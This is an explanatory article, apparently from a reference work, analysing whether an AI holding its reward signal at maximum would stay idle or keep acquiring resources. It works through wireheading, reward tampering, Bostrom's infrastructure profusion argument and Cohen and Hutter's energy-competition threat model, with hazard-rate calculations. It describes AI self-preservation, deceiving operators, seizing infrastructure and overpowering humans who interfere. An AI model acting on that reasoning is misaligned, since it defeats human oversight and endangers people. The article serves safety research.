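# Expected-utility calculus of an AI whose reward is already at its maximum

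## Reward, the reward channel and what it means to be at the maximum

Expected-utility calculus is a method for choosing between uncertain options by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adding up the products for each option, and taking the option with the highest total. AI safety researchers apply it to an AI that pursues reward itself as its goal (a reward-seeker), has gained control of the signal that delivers its reward, and holds that signal at its maximum value. Some expect such an AI to do nothing more, because nothing could raise its reward. Others expect it to keep gathering resources and to disable anyone who might interfere, because it could still lose that reward later.

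### Reward and its ceiling

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from a numerical score, called the reward. At each step the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The agent's policy is the rule that determines its next action from everything it has seen so far, and the aim is to find a policy with the highest expected total reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Richard Sutton's proposal that this aim covers "all of what we mean by goals and purposes".

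According to *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021), the reward process in practice includes a program that computes the reward, a mechanism that collects sensory data for that program, and sometimes a way for the user to update it. Together these make up the reward channel, the hardware, software and people through which a reward value reaches the AI. Everitt and colleagues distinguish the observed reward, which comes out of the channel, from the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer had in mind. In their running example, an agent pushes objects around a small grid, earning a point for each diamond in a goal area and losing one for each rock. As long as the channel works as planned, a high score means there are many diamonds in the goal area.

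Theorists usually assume that reward lies between 0 and 1. The standard case is AIXI, an idealised reward-maximiser devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI starts out ignorant of its environment. It considers every computer program that could be generating its observations and rewards, gives shorter programs more weight (a program of length *l* gets weight 2⁻ˡ), discards programs that are inconsistent with its history, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward across the rest. No computer could run it, and in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) called it more a theory or formal definition than an algorithm. It models what a reward-maximiser would do with unlimited computation.

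*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) assumes that rewards stay between 0 and 1, that the weights on later rewards shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, and that the agent has finitely many actions and possible inputs. These conditions, including the bound on reward, guarantee that an optimal policy exists. Without a finite sum, two endless streams of reward could both add up to infinity, and their totals could not be used to compare them. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that no single trade-off between early and late reward is correct for tasks without a fixed length, so somebody has to choose a discounting scheme.

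The numbers 0 and 1 are a convention, but a reward ceiling, the highest value the signal can take, is a real assumption about the machine. In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, Yampolskiy (2014) describes how a machine without a ceiling, whose reward is a running total in memory, could set out to turn the matter of the universe into memory to store an ever larger number. That machine would never reach a maximum, so the puzzle about an AI with nothing left to gain arises only where the ceiling is fixed.

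### Wireheading

Wireheading means raising a reward signal by acting on the channel that produces it, without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The term goes back to work by James Olds and Peter Milner, who in 1954 reported placing an electrode in the reward area of a rat's brain and letting the rat trigger it with a lever. The rats pressed the lever again and again, and according to Yampolskiy they would cross an electrified grid to reach it. In later experiments, according to Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), rats that could choose between food and stimulation chose stimulation to the point of starvation.

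Something similar happened in software by the early 1980s. Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, rated its own rules by how often they had contributed to a good result. One rule emerged that only looked for highly rated rules and listed itself among their proposers, which gave it a very high rating.

A sufficiently capable reward-maximiser would tamper with its reward channel on purpose. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives the example of a chess program that receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately capable program tries to win, but a sufficiently capable one works out that it can alter its sensors so that they always report a win. A utility agent, by contrast, has a goal that refers to the position on the board, so it gains nothing from a false report. The reward-maximiser would also plug itself into the philosopher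 Robert Nozick's experience machine, a device that offers perfectly pleasant delusions, while the utility agent would refuse. All claims here about an AI at maximum reward concern the reward-maximiser.

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that training could produce such an agent even when the designers mean the reward only as a sign of something else. The paper notes that an agent which receives a large reward for some state of the world may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied its designers, and no observation can refute this. The argument does not settle the empirical question of whether the systems people actually train come to seek reward in this way.

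Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, work out when an AIXI-like agent with reward between 0 and 1 would tamper with its own inputs. They give it access to a "delusion box", meaning any mechanism that lets it rewrite its inputs before they arrive. Suppose the agent assigns probability *p* to such a box existing, and in a world with a box would expect an average reward of *m* if it left the box alone. Programming the box to report 1 forever has an expected average reward of more than *p*. Leaving it alone has one of less than *pm* + (1 − *p*), even if the agent would score perfectly in a world without a box. The agent therefore prefers to use the box whenever *p* is greater than 1/(2 − *m*). For example, if *m* is 0.5, the agent switches by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. If *m* is 0.9, it may need to be about 91% sure. A higher *m* raises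 this threshold, but the threshold stays below 1 for any *m* below 1, so a sufficiently confident agent would still use the box.

Everitt and colleagues divide tampering into two kinds. In reward function tampering, the agent influences the program that computes its reward, or the feedback that trains that program. For instance, a device that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer could write its own update and install a reward function fixed at the maximum. In a version of the diamond grid where the agent can change how much rocks and diamonds count, the optimal agent sets both to +1 and collects everything. In input tampering, the agent leaves the program alone and feeds it false information. Their example is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses the bug to make it look as if it has arrived, and stops driving.

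Both kinds count as wireheading here, and both differ from the wider problem of reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a badly chosen reward while the measurement works properly. For example, an AI in a boat-racing game learned to circle one spot, collecting a stray reward without finishing the race, but it left the reward channel intact. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, argue that reward hacking calls for a better specification of the task, while wireheading calls for systems that cannot get control of their reward signals.

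Everitt and colleagues note in a footnote that an AI has no incentive to tamper with its reward function if that function already assigns the maximal reward to every state. An AI that has rewritten its reward function this way therefore has no reason to rewrite it again. If it still has a reason to act, that reason must be to keep what it has.

### Expected utility and its arbitrary scale

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the agent prefers it. In an invented example, an AI compares two plans for the next ten years. It assigns utility 1 to keeping its maximal reward for all ten years, 0.5 to keeping it for five, and 0 to losing it immediately. Plan A has an 80% chance of ten years and a 20% chance of immediate loss. Plan B has a 50% chance of ten years and a 50% chance of five.

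- Plan A: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80
- Plan B: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

The AI picks plan A. If we multiply every utility by 1,000 and add 50, the three outcomes are worth 1,050, 550 and 50. Plan A then comes to 850 and plan B to 800, so the AI still picks plan A. In general, for any positive *a* and any *b*, replacing each utility *u* with *au* + *b* turns an expected utility *E* into *aE* + *b*, because the probabilities add up to 1. The same formula applies to every plan and *a* is positive, so the plans stay in the same order.

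A reward ceiling of a million gives an AI no stronger motive than a ceiling of 1, provided that all other rewards are scaled up by the same factor. In the gridworld simulations in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019), a wireheading agent sets its reward to the largest integer that the programming language handles safely, about 10¹⁶. If every reward in that world were divided by 10¹⁶, the agent's best policy would be the same. That policy depends on how the gaps in reward between outcomes compare with one another and how likely each outcome is.

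Subtracting a constant from the reward at each step can change what an AI prefers, even though subtracting one from the utility of every whole outcome cannot. Suppose an AI receives 1 unit a year and can either run for ten years or shut down after two. The totals are 10 and 2, so it keeps running. If its designers subtract 2 from each year's reward, the totals become −10 and −2, and it prefers to shut down, because the longer run loses 20 and the shorter one loses only 4. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove a result of this form for an agent that knows its environment and for which death amounts to a reward of zero from then on. The agent avoids certain death if its rewards are never negative, but seeks it if the designers shift the range to run from −1 to 0.

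Shifting the scale to run from −1 to 0 makes the maximal reward 0, which is also the value of being dead, so an AI at the maximum would lose nothing by dying. Using the usual scale from 0 to 1 therefore means making a substantive assumption that losing the reward is worse than keeping it, and the rest of the calculation depends on that assumption.

### The question

Let the reward be 1 in every year in which the AI still controls its channel and 0 in every year after it has lost it. Write *P*ₖ for the probability that it still has control in year *k*, and γₖ for the weight it gives to reward in that year. Its expected utility, scaled so that certain and permanent control is worth 1, is

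*V* = (γ₁*P*₁ + γ₂*P*₂ + γ₃*P*₃ + …) / (γ₁ + γ₂ + γ₃ + …).

The size of the reward has dropped out of the calculation. The AI can still change how likely it is to keep the signal and for how long, and the *P*ₖ include both.

Ring and Orseau reach the same conclusion by a different argument. They let the environment overwrite the agent's code, and in a simplified case they allow only two programs, the original agent and a "simpleton" that always acts the same way and sets the reward to 0. The agent then gets reward 1 exactly when its code is intact, so the best reward-maximising policy is identical to the best policy of an agent whose only task is to survive. They argue this for an agent that already knows its environment, and consider it reasonable to assume the same of learning agents. The result identifies the agent's goal but leaves the means largely open. When they discuss how a related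 agent might make itself safe, they mention hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating with the environment, which would affect others very differently.

Yampolskiy describes the two usual views of what such a system would do. The first is that a system able to give itself counterfeit reward loses any drive to do what people would find useful, so nobody would have a reason to pay for building one. The second, which he takes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that the system may subdue or even kill everyone, because each person could push its reward below the maximum. Cohen and Hutter side with the second view, and concluded in The Decoder, a news site about AI, that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a more general form of this worry, "infrastructure profusion",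 in which an AI turns most available matter into infrastructure for some goal, however modest.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) adds that the danger would begin before the AI has secured its reward. Human operators might notice the tampering and undo it, so even the prospect of tampering gives the AI a reason to preserve itself and deceive them. The two answers can be put as a disagreement about the probabilities *P*ₖ. The AI should acquire more resources if having them would raise these probabilities by more than trying to get them would lower them, and otherwise it should stay where it is.

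This comparison is meaningful only if the AI values future reward. An agent that cares only about the present step gives no weight to later years, so it could want nothing more than a maximal reading now. Designers could build such an agent deliberately, and Cohen and colleagues discuss this short-sightedness, called myopia, as one way to avoid the problem.

The AI must also plan. A rat that starves at the lever loses its reward because it fails to look ahead. Tomasik (2014), in an essay on whether AIs would wirehead, imagines a light-seeking robot pressed forever against a lightbulb, and expects such simple learners to get stuck and accomplish little. In the gridworlds of Majha and colleagues, agents with limited computing power did not always find the opportunity to wirehead, but they found it consistently once the planner looked far enough ahead. An agent with the same foresight would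 later recognize that someone might switch it off.

Finally, the AI must stay competent after it takes over the channel, which depends partly on how it tampers. An agent that rewrites its reward function can still observe the world accurately, while one that replaces its observations with false, rewarding ones may not be able to. Everitt and colleagues note that replacing observations is less tempting when the agent and its reward function share them, because the agent may need them. Ring and Orseau avoid the problem by giving their agent a false reward but accurate information about everything else, so that, unlike a human drug user, it keeps its full capacity to reason. An AI that lost this capacity could not do the calculation, and would stay put whatever the probabilities were.

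## The argument that a goal already reached still calls for more resources

An AI that already has its maximum reward and can still plan has a reason to act only if acting would help it keep that reward. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that some action would always help, and that this leads to infrastructure profusion, where the AI might keep building computers, backup systems or defences.

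### The premises

Bostrom does not number his premises, but the argument needs four:

1. A rational agent is never completely certain that it has reached its goal, or that the goal will stay reached.
2. With more resources, the agent can always reduce the remaining doubt at least slightly.
3. The agent cares about nothing except its goal, so it has no competing use for those resources.
4. The agent takes whichever action has the highest expected utility, however small the margin.

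The conclusion is that the agent keeps acquiring resources even when, to all appearances, it has already succeeded.

An AI knows whether it has reached a goal only through its sensors and memory, which could mislead it. A Bayesian agent holds its beliefs as probabilities and revises them as evidence comes in. Bostrom argues that such an agent would never put the chance that it has failed at exactly zero.

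The idea that more resources help with almost any goal is older than Bostrom's book. Omohundro (2008) argued that any reasonably sophisticated AI will look ahead and choose the actions it believes are most likely to meet its goals. This gives it a drive to improve itself, because improvements to its software benefit it over its entire future. He argued that it would also have drives to protect itself and acquire resources. Bostrom adopted the idea but avoids the word "drive", which suggests an inner urge. He notes that people have good reason to file their tax returns, but nobody would call that a drive. On his account, an AI would likewise guard its reward because it expects worse results otherwise.

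This argument is part of a larger case, which John Danaher sets out in a commentary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. The first superintelligent AI could gain a decisive advantage over every other intelligence, its intelligence would not make it benevolent, and almost any final goal would give it a reason to acquire resources without restriction. People are made of resources and depend on them, so such an AI could threaten their existence. Bostrom uses infrastructure profusion to answer an obvious response to this case, which is to give the AI a goal that needs few resources.

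### Paperclips and the Riemann hypothesis

Bostrom's best-known example is an AI that manages a factory and has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It converts the Earth and then growing parts of the observable universe into paperclips. The AI has a reason to acquire more matter even without any doubt, because more matter means more paperclips. Its goal has no maximum, so the example is of little help in understanding an AI that has already reached one.

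Bostrom then changes the goal to making at least one million paperclips. After its factory has made a million, the AI still has a reason to continue. It might have miscounted, or some of the paperclips might be defective, and making more lowers the chance that it has fallen short. He adds that the AI has nothing to lose by carrying on.

An AI that maximises expected utility will keep working however small its doubt that it has reached its goal, if more work would reduce that doubt. Suppose it assigns utility 1 to having made at least a million paperclips and 0 to having made fewer, and after a careful count it puts the chance of a shortfall at one in a billion. If another thousand paperclips would halve that chance, making them raises its expected utility by half a billionth. Halting would not raise it at all, so the AI makes them. A person would not bother for so small a gain, but the AI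 will unless its utility function also counts the trouble.

If the goal is exactly one million paperclips, extra ones would spoil the result. The AI can still recount them, inspect each one repeatedly, and build ever more computing hardware to search for some obscure way it might have failed. In an earlier paper, Bostrom applies the same reasoning to a goal of 32 paperclips. He grants that each further test would bring much less benefit than the one before, but the agent would keep testing as long as no other action had a higher expected utility. *Superintelligence 12*, a post for an online reading group on the book, uses a goal of ten paperclips. It suggests further research on whether anyone could ask for ten paperclips without also asking for the universe to be devoted to slightly improving the odds of success.

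Another test is useful only if its result could change what the AI does next. Bostrom acknowledges in a note that, in formal models, information that will never affect a decision is worth nothing. A recount can meet this condition, because an AI that found a paperclip missing would make another. But if the AI worries that it is hallucinating, a recount by the same faulty mind might repeat the error and would not reduce the doubt. Whether more resources can always reduce doubt therefore depends on the particular doubts an agent has, and the fact that doubt never reaches zero does not show that they can.

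In the third case, the AI's goal is to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture. It turns the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged for computation, including the atoms in the bodies of the people who wanted the answer. Bostrom credits the idea to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. The proof or disproof would itself be harmless, and all the damage comes from the hardware. A clamped reward signal would also be harmless in itself, since it takes up almost no room. But the mathematician AI is still working towards its answer and has an obvious use for more computing power, while an AI at its reward ceiling already has what it wanted.

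### The clamped reward signal

Bostrom imagines an AI whose final goal is to maximise the time-discounted integral of its future reward signal, which means the total of all future reward, with later reward counting for less. Once it is powerful enough, the AI short-circuits the reward pathway and clamps the signal at its maximum. Bostrom argues that it would not then lose interest in the world, as the comparison with a heroin addict might suggest, because even an addict is "motivated to take actions to ensure a continued supply of his drug".

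The AI may also need very little of its time or intelligence to enjoy its reward, which leaves most of its abilities free for other work. Since it values only the signal, it should use everything available to increase the signal's "volume and duration" or to lower the risk of a future disruption. It could always add another backup system. If it ran out of ways to reduce the risk directly, it could build more computing hardware to look for new ones. Bostrom concludes that wireheading entails "a policy of unlimited expansion and resource acquisition" in a utility-maximising agent that has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that nobody can stop it. He concedes in a note that some reinforcement learning systems might safely incapacitate themselves when they discover wireheading, but warns that a design relying on this could easily fail.

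A fixed ceiling removes one of these motives, because the AI cannot increase a reward that is already at its maximum. But if the AI adds up reward over every step of computation, faster hardware gives it more steps per year and so a larger total, even with each step capped at 1. An AI that counts reward by the calendar year gains nothing from running faster, so its only remaining motives for seeking resources are to make the reward last longer and to keep it safe.

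The reward case also differs from the paperclip cases in what the AI is uncertain about. Once an AI has made a million paperclips, no later event can change that, so it can only doubt whether it really did, and its only remedy is to check or to make more. An AI holding its reward at the maximum is uncertain about the future, because someone might cut the power, a component might fail, or an asteroid might strike. These are ordinary physical dangers, and it is much more plausible that resources would reduce them than that a thousandth recount would find a missing paperclip.

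An AI that expects many more years of maximal reward has something to lose, because a failed attempt to make those years safer could forfeit them. Bostrom's remark that the AI loses nothing by carrying on fits an agent whose paperclips already exist. The argument that more resources can help is stronger for the reward-seeker, but trying to acquire them also puts its future reward at risk.

### Versions for reward-seekers

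Ring and Orseau reached a similar conclusion from a formal model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent that controls its own inputs should behave as if survival were its only task. Their result gives an exact meaning to the premise that a goal may not stay reached, but it does not show that survival requires many resources. An agent in a quiet environment might survive with the ones it has.

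How much the agent minds being destroyed depends on the range of its rewards. Martin and colleagues attribute this to how they represent death. The probabilities of the agent's next inputs add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability that there will be no next input. Death has a value of 0, which stays fixed when designers shift the other rewards, unless they add an explicit death state and choose its reward.

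In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) imagine a Bayesian agent whose operator sits in Oxford and types in its rewards at a keyboard. The agent might believe that its reward equals whatever number someone enters at that keyboard, or that its reward reflects how satisfied the operators are. If the first belief is right, the best plan includes taking over the keyboard, so an ordinary Bayesian agent would benefit from trying this once to find out. A successful trial would leave it confident that the number entered at the keyboard determines its reward.

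Cohen and Hutter then remark that successful and stable wireheading "could plausibly require asserting control over all existing infrastructure". This remark depends mostly on the word "stable". An agent might need only a moment's access to enter a 1, but to keep entering it permanently, it must deal with anyone who could disconnect the keyboard, the computer or the power station. The remark gives the older argument a concrete setting but no independent support, since Cohen and Hutter cite Bostrom and Omohundro for it. They also describe the discussion as informal and say they have not settled the matter.

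The fullest version of the argument builds on the 2022 paper by Cohen and colleagues. In The Decoder, two of the researchers explain how an agent that tampers with its reward comes into conflict with people. Their example is a "magic box" that displays a number, which the agent sees through a camera and receives as its reward. An agent that can interfere with the camera's view will never stop trying to make it more probable that the camera sees a 1 forever. It can always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans. People would then be competing with a very advanced agent for every joule of usable energy on Earth. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the agent would win and leave no energy for things like growing food.

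Each step of the argument needs its own assumption. The agent has to think of the hypothesis that its reward is the reading itself, and must not be built with a strong bias towards the goal its designers meant. If it is unsure which is right, an experiment to tell them apart must be worth running. The agent must be able to take control of the camera through the actions available to it, and more energy must keep making that control safer. Finally, it has to be able to defeat people who resist. This last assumption is the most demanding, because an agent could be able to fool a camera but unable to beat the rest of the world in a struggle over energy.

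The three dangers also call for different responses. Protecting a camera from cosmic rays takes shielding, and protecting it from asteroids takes tracking and deflection. Neither obviously requires fighting anyone. Only the danger from humans gives the agent a direct motive to act against them, and humans may become more likely to interfere if they see the agent taking their energy. The agent would want every joule only if each additional joule reduced the total danger, including any danger created by its own expansion.

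### Pinker's objection

In a passage that *Superintelligence 12* quotes, the psychologist Steven Pinker rejects the idea that superhumanly intelligent robots would want to depose their masters or take over the world. He argues that intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and that the goals come from elsewhere. In his view, people who expect a takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He attributes the ambitions of human despots to natural selection in one species of primate, and suggests that an AI without that history might solve any problem it is given without wanting to dominate anyone.

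Bostrom agrees that intelligence and goals are separate, and his own argument depends on it. His AI needs no wish for power, because all that matters to it is how probable its goal is. It has a reason to control a power station only if doing so makes continued reward more likely. Pinker's evolutionary explanation of why people seek power does not affect this calculation, so it gives no reason to think that an AI would refrain from seeking power.

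Under this reply, whether takeover is worthwhile depends on probabilities that someone would have to estimate. Even if extra resources would be useful to the AI, taking control of the world would have to leave its reward safer than a modest alternative, such as adding a second power supply and avoiding attention. Pinker also describes an evil genius with an army of robots, who would need loyal and competent accomplices and would have to escape detection, betrayal, blunders and bad luck. He means a human villain, but an AI that tried to seize power would face several of the same hazards, and each would lower the expected utility of the attempt.

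### Costs and the assumption of maximising

The argument shows that an AI at its reward ceiling would have some use for more resources, but not that trying to get them is worth the risk. An AI that cares about nothing except its reward would want a power station only to protect that reward, and trying to seize one could make it lose the reward. Suppose, hypothetically, that an idle AI would keep its reward with probability 99.9%, and that extra resources would raise this to 99.95%. If trying to get the resources carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing everything, the AI's overall probability of keeping its reward is about 99.85%, so it should stay idle. If the chance is one in ten thousand, the probability is about 99.94%, so it should make the attempt. In both cases the AI is never certain of keeping its reward, resources reduce its doubt, and it wants nothing else, so these premises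 alone don't determine whether it should seek more resources.

Bostrom expects gathering resources to take little effort because the effort needed falls as technology matures. An AI that could build a self-replicating spacecraft would need only one successful launch, and the craft's descendants could then gather resources from much of the observable universe. He argues that this would be worthwhile even for an AI that cared only about one small region, such as its home planet, because it could use the resources to build ever stronger defences there. An AI with a single reward channel to protect is in much the same position.

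However, he says that acquiring more resources may often not be worth the effort for agents that lack the technology to expand easily or that compete with others of similar power. His conclusion about the wireheaded AI also assumes a decisive strategic advantage. An AI might take control of its reward signal long before it has that advantage, and it would then have to decide whether to expand while people still controlled the power grid.

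More capability can also create new dangers. One reason Bostrom gives for why an all-powerful agent might decline to develop a technology is that it could threaten the agent's own stability, as when a world government avoids inventions that would help rebels. Similarly, an AI that built thousands of backup sites would have thousands of places where something could go wrong or an intruder could get in.

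Bostrom argues that discounting later reward does not remove the motive to expand, because an agent that discounts the benefits of a distant expedition also discounts its costs. This argument holds when the costs and benefits fall at about the same time. In a fight for resources, however, the AI risks losing its reward now in return for greater safety later, and a high discount rate makes that exchange less attractive.

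The argument also assumes, without proof, that the AI maximises. A participant in the reading group restated Pinker's point that what matters is whether someone designs a mind around a single mathematically optimal objective. The participant cited the economist Herbert Simon's observation that people settle for answers that are good enough. Another participant replied that natural selection made human minds messy, but someone who writes a mind from scratch can give it one utility function. Neither comment establishes what developers will build. Bostrom considers an AI that settles for "good enough" and doubts that this would make it safe, but his claim that an agent never finishes depends on the agent pursuing even the smallest gain.

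It is also uncertain whether reinforcement learning produces agents that maximise reward at all. Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview about the 2022 paper, covers whether reward is the optimisation target. A trained system might instead pursue the tasks that used to earn it reward, in which case holding the signal at its maximum would not satisfy it. If it does pursue reward but ignores any improvement smaller than one part in a million, it will stop expanding once the next backup adds less than that. That might happen after it builds two spare computers or only after it covers a continent with them, depending on how quickly the gains shrink.

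## How much certainty more resources buy

When an AI is at its reward ceiling, each addition to its resources should raise its expected reward by less than the one before. How soon these gains become negligible depends partly on what "maximum" means, because the word can describe several situations in which an AI has quite different things to gain.

### Four kinds of maximum

In the main case, the AI collects a capped reward at every step. It can never receive more than 1 per step, but its total grows for as long as it stays in control, so it can gain by making that control last longer. Bostrom's clamped reward signal works like this.

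More resources gain an AI less if it has to reach its target only once, as with Bostrom's million paperclips. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the value of a plan for an agent whose only aim is to bring about some success event is the probability that the event happens. More resources can therefore add no more to that value than the agent's remaining chance of failure. A stream of reward has no such limit, because the AI risks losing it again every year.

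A reward number limited only by the memory that stores it has no fixed maximum. A counter with *n* binary digits can hold any value up to 2ⁿ − 1, so one extra digit more than doubles the highest value. An agent that can move the number to a larger memory is therefore like Yampolskiy's machine without a ceiling. If the agent's goal refers to one particular counter of fixed size, the maximum is fixed and the main case applies.

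A reward with a set point penalizes overshooting as much as undershooting. Suppose an AI receives a penalty equal to the square of the difference between a room's temperature and 20 degrees. If the temperature typically strays by half a degree, the penalty averages 0.25, and more equipment could reduce it by at most that much. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) describes agents trained on a related signal, which rewarded them for relieving their needs and had a provable cap on its total. An agent that receives only penalties also has no reason to prolong them, like the agent with negative rewards that Martin and colleagues studied.

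### The value of a reward that might be lost

In the main case, the AI receives 1 unit of reward per year while it controls its channel and nothing after it loses control. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, define the two quantities that the calculation uses. Survival, *s*(*t*), is the probability that the agent is still alive at time *t*, which here means that it still has its maximal reward. The hazard rate is the speed at which the logarithm of survival falls:

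*h*(*t*) = −d/d*t* ln *s*(*t*).

If the hazard rate is a constant *h*, then *s*(*t*) = e^(−*ht*). For small values, *h* is almost exactly the chance of losing the reward within a year. The AI also gives less weight to later reward, at a discount rate ρ, so that a unit of reward *t* years from now counts for e^(−ρ*t*). Multiplying this weight by the probability of survival and adding up over all future time gives

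*V* = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρ*t*) e^(−*ht*) d*t* = 1/(ρ + *h*).

*V* is in reward-years, where one reward-year is a full year at the maximum with no discount. The two rates, *h* and ρ, enter the formula in the same way. Fedus and colleagues point out that, in reinforcement learning generally, an agent that discounts exponentially values the future exactly as if it faced a known, constant risk of not surviving to collect its reward. But an AI may be able to lower *h* by acquiring resources, while ρ is part of what it wants.

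If the AI does not discount future reward, *V* is 1/*h*, the number of years it can expect to keep its reward. Suppose resources would cut the hazard from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in a million. The chance of getting through any given year rises only from 99.99% to 99.9999%, but the expected duration rises from 10,000 years to a million. With a discount rate of 1% a year, the same cut raises *V* from 99.01 to 99.99, a gain of about 1%. The table gives the result for other discount rates, all illustrative.

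| Discount rate per year | *V* at *h* = 1 in 10,000 | *V* at *h* = 1 in a million | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100-fold |
| 0.01% | 5,000 | 9,901 | 98% |
| 0.1% | 909.1 | 999.0 | 9.9% |
| 1% | 99.01 | 99.99 | 1.0% |
| 10% | 9.990 | 10.000 | 0.1% |

Perfect safety would raise *V* from 1/(ρ + *h*) to 1/ρ, a proportional gain of *h*/ρ. So an AI whose hazard is already far below its discount rate has little left to gain, however many resources it acquires. *Superintelligence 12* mentions that short time horizons should make long-term investment in infrastructure less valuable, and *h*/ρ measures the size of this effect.

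Researchers usually set a discount factor per step instead of a rate per year, so the annual discount rate also depends on how long a step lasts. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of AIXI and related agents, uses a factor of 0.99, which gives little weight to rewards much more than 100 steps away. If a step were a year, that would be a discount rate of about 1%, as in the fourth row of the table. If a step were a second, most of the weight would be on rewards in the next two minutes, and removing a hazard of 1 in 10,000 a year would raise *V* by about three parts in ten billion. The same discount factor could therefore produce an agent with a strong interest in its long-term safety or practically none, depending on the length of a step.

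A discount rate of zero brings back the problem of infinite totals. If two plans each have some chance of reducing the hazard to zero forever, both have infinite expected value, so the formula can't rank them even if one is a thousand times likelier to succeed. One remedy is to fix an end date. Without discounting, an AI that counts only the next 1,000 years would value its position at 951.6 reward-years with a hazard of 1 in 10,000, and at 999.5 with a hazard of 1 in a million. That is a gain of about 5%, compared with about a hundredfold with no end date.

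At the other extreme, an AI might assume that it faces no hazard. Hibbard acknowledges that his own framework for utility-maximising agents makes this assumption, because its agent cannot die or become incapacitated. With no hazard, an AI whose reward stays at its maximum already has a *V* of 1/ρ, and no resource could raise it. Hibbard also notes that an agent in his framework takes a protective or acquisitive step only if the step increases its expected utility, so one with a permanently clamped reward would have no reason to take such a step.

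### Backups and common-cause failure

The simplest way to lower the hazard is to keep spare copies of whatever could fail. Suppose an AI keeps *n* copies of its reward channel, each copy fails in a given year with probability *p*, the failures are independent, and the AI repairs any broken copies before the next year begins. The AI loses its reward only if all the copies fail in the same year, which has probability *pⁿ*. If *p* is 1%, the yearly chance of loss is 1 in 100 with one copy, 1 in 10,000 with two and 1 in a million with three.

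For an AI that discounts at 1% a year, the returns diminish fast. The second copy raises *V* from 50 to about 99 reward-years, the third adds about 1 more, and the fourth adds 0.01. For an AI that does not discount, each additional copy multiplies the expected duration by 100, so the fourth adds far more years than the second. Safety has diminishing returns, as is usually claimed, when measured by the yearly probability of loss, but not necessarily when measured by the quantity the AI is maximising.

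Real copies are never fully independent. A common-cause failure is one event that destroys all the copies at once, such as a flaw in their shared software, a failure of their shared power grid, or a government order to shut them all down. If such an event has a yearly probability *c*, the total yearly hazard is about *c* + *pⁿ*, and adding copies cannot push it below *c*. The next table assumes that *p* is 1% and *c* is 1 in 100,000.

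| Copies | Yearly hazard | Expected years, no discounting | *V* at a 1% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.001% | 99.9 | 49.98 |
| 2 | 0.011% | 9,091 | 98.91 |
| 3 | 0.0011% | 90,909 | 99.89 |
| 4 | 0.001001% | 99,900 | 99.90 |
| Unlimited | 0.001% | 100,000 | 99.90 |

The fourth copy is nearly useless to the AI that discounts. The AI that doesn't discount gains about 9,000 years from it, but further copies can add only another 100 years, because the risk is then close to its floor.

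The floor can be much higher than this. Suppose one in every hundred failures that hit one copy would also hit all the others. With *p* at 1%, the common-cause hazard is then 1 in 10,000 a year. Two copies bring the total to about 2 in 10,000, a third brings it almost down to the floor, and further copies make almost no difference. An AI in this position would do better to make its copies different from one another, with different software, power supplies and locations. That takes far fewer resources than copying the same design across a continent.

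### Two hazard curves

Let *R* be the resources the AI holds, *f* the floor that no amount of resources removes, and *a* the size of the hazard that resources can reduce. The hazard might fall exponentially:

*h* = *f* + *a*·e^(−*kR*).

Each additional unit then removes the same fraction of the reducible hazard. Independent backups behave this way, since *pⁿ* is the same as e^(−*kn*) with *k* = ln(1/*p*). Alternatively, the hazard might fall in proportion to 1/*R*:

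*h* = *f* + *a*/*R*.

Here the AI has to double its resources to halve the reducible hazard, so every halving costs twice as much as the last.

The slower curve can arise when an AI searches for hidden flaws. Suppose a flaw shows itself at an average rate of λ times a year, and the AI repairs it once it appears in a test. After *t* years of testing, the flaw remains with probability e^(−λ*t*), so it adds λe^(−λ*t*) to the expected hazard. This is largest for flaws with λ = 1/*t*, for which it equals 1/(e*t*), or about 0.37/*t*. Testing will probably have caught the more frequent flaws by then, and the rarer ones add little to the hazard. Together, *N* flaws add at most about 0.37*N*/*t*. Running the tests on ten times as many machines cuts this limit to a tenth, but no amount of testing brings it to zero.

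For illustration, let the discount rate ρ be 1% a year, the reducible hazard *a* 1%, and the floor *f* 1 in 100,000. On the exponential curve, let each unit of resources cut the reducible hazard tenfold. The most the AI could still gain, as a fraction of its present *V*, is (*h* − *f*)/(ρ + *f*). This drops to one part in a million after 6 units on the exponential curve and after about a million units on the 1/*R* curve. If a unit is a data centre, an AI on the exponential curve could stop at about six, while one on the 1/*R* curve would want more than people have ever built.

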